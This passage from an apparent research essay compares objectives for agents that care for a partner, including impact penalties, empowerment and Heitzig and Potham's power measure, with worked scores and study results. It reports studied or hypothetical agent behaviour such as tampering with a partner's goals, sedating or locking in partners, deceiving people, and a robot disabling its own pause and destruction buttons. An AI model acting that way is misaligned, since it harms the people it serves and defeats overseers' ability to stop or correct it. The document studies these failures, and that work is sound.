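A discussion under *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* considers a simpler proposal, which is to penalize an agent for how far the world departs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The designer would not need to sort causal routes. The penalty might discourage the agent from changing its partner's set point, but it would also penalize feeding a starving partner.

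Suppose the agent pays a penalty p at every step for each unit by which the partner's energy or set point differs from its value under inaction. Feeding raises the energy from 4 to 9, and alteration lowers the set point from 10 to 4, so the scores are

helping: 16.5 − 5p

moving the set point: 17.9 − 6p

Helping beats moving the set point when p is above 1.4, and beats ignoring the partner when p is below 3.3. Between these values it beats both, but only because feeding stops one unit short of the set point. If the agent fed its partner perfectly, helping and moving the set point would each change the partner by six units, and no penalty of this kind could put helping ahead. Leaving changes neither the partner's energy nor its set point, so it still scores 17.9 however large the penalty is.

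## Rewarding the partner's ability to look after itself

A drugged partner, a locked-up partner and a dead partner can all have a deviation term of zero, though none of them can do much for itself. A designer could therefore score the partner's ability to pursue its own ends alongside its drive:

D = D_self + w × D_partner + c × (ability the partner has lost)

Here c sets how much each unit of lost ability counts. Ability can be measured in bits. A partner that can choose among eight outcomes has 3 bits of ability, because 2³ = 8, and it loses one bit each time the number of outcomes halves.

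People can also be satisfied without being able to look after themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment.

A vulnerable body already makes ability depend on energy. Agents in Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field, for example, cannot move when their energy is below −0.7. But the deviation term hardly reflects this dependence. A meal that takes the partner from −0.85 to −0.75 lowers the term by 0.08, though the partner still cannot move. The next meal takes it to −0.65 and lets it move again, but lowers the term by only 0.07. The coupled agent benefits from its partner's mobility later and indirectly, because a partner that can fetch its own food stays closer to its set point.

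### What others can still achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the state in which it leaves the world. The agent does its task and stops, and then others act. At its last step, the agent receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

where r₁ is its ordinary reward and s′ is the final state. V is a value function, which gives the total reward that someone else can expect to collect from s′ onwards. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so it averages over many possible value functions, weighting each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much its own reward and other agents' prospects count.

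Averaging V across the other agents favours the majority. In one example, agents play with a doll and then leave it for whoever comes next. An agent that uses the average leaves the doll close to most of the others, while one that uses the lowest V leaves it where the agent with the longest walk has as short a walk as possible. In another version, the agent loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for making them better off, so it leaves the doll where it found it. Other versions give each agent its own coefficient or count only the agent with the worst prospects.

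The version that counts only losses would be a poor way to get a hungry partner fed, but it might work well alongside coupling, because the deviation term already gives the agent a reason to help.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let two agents act at the same time and gave the first a share α₂ of the second's reward. Both agents needed the same key to make a box.

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
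|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 1/90 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so a very small coefficient is enough. The first agent loses another 8 by waiting and spares the second a loss of 8, which is worthwhile only when α₂ is above 1.

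An agent with this kind of reward can sometimes avoid a bad final assessment by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if the agent loses reward at every step and doesn't discount the future. They leave open how a designer would obtain a realistic set of value functions, and warn that with the wrong set an agent could harm others while appearing to help them.

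### Empowerment and choice

Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its own future states, without reference to any goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions and the state it ends up in. Mutual information is how much one can learn about that state from knowing the actions. In a fully predictable world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A partner that can reach eight squares has 3 bits, one locked in a room with two squares has 1 bit, and an unconscious partner has none.

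In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. They imagined someone facing a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through or clear a path, and they wanted it to clear the path.

In one test, four blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. An assistant that had to guess between two possible goals, one of them correct, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When every square was a possible goal, its success rate fell to 50%. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person waited beside it, giving no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

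Calculating someone else's empowerment requires a list of their possible actions and a simulator. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques instead used measures of choice that an agent can estimate by watching, such as the number of states its partner can reach within n steps. Their helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better, but maximizing choice led to worse behaviour in some cases. Myers and colleagues developed a learned estimate of empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). It did much better than Du and colleagues' method in moderately and highly complex gridworlds, where the older method did worse than a random assistant.

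Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. When a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. They therefore trained an assistant to write only the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

In a double-blind study, 18 people compared this assistant with an untrained one that made short suggestions. Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more, and they accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's. But the trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long, so participants may have just liked being interrupted less. Predictability is also only a rough proxy for empowerment.

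### Counting the goals a person could reach

Empowerment counts every state equally, whether or not anyone would want to reach it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that power is the ability to attain a wide range of goals. For each goal a person might have, their robot estimates C, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

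I = log₂ Σ C²

They derive this form from a list of axioms that allow any exponent above 1, and they suggest 2 as a natural choice. Squaring C favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(2 × 1) = 1 bit, but someone who can choose between two coin tosses, which together have four possible outcomes at 50% each, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The measure also allows for human error. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could, whereas a robot using this measure stops adding options when mistakes outweigh the extra choice. By the formula, with an exponent of 2 and a fairly careful person, this happens when the person gets what they wanted only slightly more than half the time, which seems a lot of mistakes to accept. The robot also checks orders, and in one example with a 10% error rate, it asks for confirmation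 once before it obeys.

The 2026 paper is theoretical. The experimental evidence comes from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the approach.

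### Adding ability to the worked model

Suppose that the hungry partner in the worked model can still do everything it normally does, and starts with 3 bits of ability. Heavy sedation and death each take all three, provided that the designer scores a dead partner as having no ability. With c set to 1, the scores are:

| Option | Partner's ability (bits) | Score without the ability term | Score with it |
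|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the partner | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Move the set point to 4 | 3 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Mask the partner's expression | 3 | 17.75 | 17.75 |
| Sedate the partner heavily | 0 | 17.75 | 14.75 |
| Leave, if coupling stops out of range | 3 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Eliminate the partner, if its deviation term drops to zero | 0 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

Helping beats both heavy sedation and killing when c is above about 0.47. The term also discourages force-feeding, which the path-specific objective permitted. An agent that tied its partner down to feed it would score 13.5 instead of 16.5. Under persistent coupling, an agent gained 1.65 by locking in a partner that wanted to leave for a riskier life. With the term added, the agent would lose 0.35 if the lock took away two bits.

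Moving the set point, masking hunger and leaving still beat helping, because none of them reduces what the partner can do. Heitzig and Potham's measure covers what a person could attain under every goal they might have. The robot therefore doesn't need to know anyone's goals, but tampering with the goal a person actually has also leaves its reward unchanged.

This result can change if hunger also weakens the partner. Suppose hunger leaves it with only 1 bit of ability, and feeding it restores all 3. The starting drive is now 20, and helping scores 18.5. Moving the set point scores 17.9 and masking scores 17.75, since neither restores the partner's ability. Helping beats both when c is above 0.7. If the ability term also stopped when the partner was out of range, leaving would still win with 19.9. So the ability term can protect a partner from alteration, but only when low energy also disables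 the partner.

Rewarding the partner's ability can't replace the deviation term. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing and grid worlds, the Partner has no actions, so it has no empowerment whether it is full or starving. A Possessor rewarded only for the Partner's empowerment would have no reason to feed it. In the two-dimensional field, such an agent would feed a partner that couldn't move, but it could ignore hunger that never threatened to immobilize its partner.

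### Partners who want fewer options

Some partners would rather be less able to look after themselves. A dying patient in pain may want morphine even if it puts them to sleep. If the pain keeps them two units from their set point, relieving it lowers the agent's drive by 2, but heavy sedation raises it by 3.25, so the agent withholds the morphine. Raising c to protect other partners from sedation would make the agent withhold morphine from patients in even worse pain.

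A partner that only wants to rest could have a similar problem. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, how well people make decisions can depend on their state, so the robot has a reason to bring about states in which they decide better. It could do this by teaching them, or perhaps by giving a stimulant to someone who wanted to sleep.

People also give up options deliberately, for example by making a promise or retiring. Heitzig and Potham's robot would eventually carry out an irreversible order, because if it always refused, the person could never achieve what they ordered. But it has a reason to delay, since the person can change their mind until it acts.

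In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyse, the robot leaves its pause button working but disables its destruction button, because the person would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If it considers its help valuable enough, it disables the pause button too. A partner that wanted to manage without such an agent might be unable to get rid of it.

A designer could let the partner waive the ability term for a particular choice. This would allow the morphine and the retirement, but a persuasive agent could abuse the waiver, just as it could abuse the partner's approval to move an anchored set point.

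### Inflating the partner's ability

Some options add many bits but are of little use. Ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns of light, or 10 bits. An agent could lock its partner in a cell with ten switches, and by a simple count of reachable states the partner would have more ability than when it was free. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals, which would probably exclude most patterns of light. The designer then has to rely on what the models have learned about people in general, which may be a poor guide to what an unusual partner wants.

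Randomness can also raise some estimates of a partner's choice. One of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures is the entropy of the partner's future state, which is higher when that state is harder to predict. A partner on an icy floor might slide to many places without controlling where it goes. Empowerment avoids this error because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the partner's actions are known, but it is harder to calculate. Du and colleagues tried a quicker substitute based on how widely the final states varied, and it occasionally led the assistant to block the person's goal.

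A robot that plans with a learned model of the world can make errors that are harder to spot. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, in which people appear to have more power than they do.

Raising people's actual ability can also involve deception. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would leave everyone able to achieve less. They suggest adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs about each other and the robot's predictions.

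### When one partner gains at another's expense

An agent with several partners may have to take options from one to give them to another. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that cares a great deal about the gardener builds a fence around the garden, so another agent has to take a longer path.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often an assistant accidentally disempowers a bystander. They generated 400 small gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have with an assistant acting at random. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander was disempowered in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds.

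Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Those trained to infer and serve the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of gridworlds, and those trained to maximize the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander because its movements got in the way, whereas the others calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random.

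Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 gridworlds where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward, and they found no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

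Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with less power. They combine individual scores as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ protects the least powerful more strongly. At ξ = 1, if two people each have a choice between two outcomes, no gain for one can justify taking away the other's choice. Two other people could still gain enough to justify it. They prove that the protection holds against up to 2^ξ − 1 others, so protecting one person's last choice against the interests of a million people would take a ξ of about 20. At that value, the robot would serve almost exclusively whoever had the least power.
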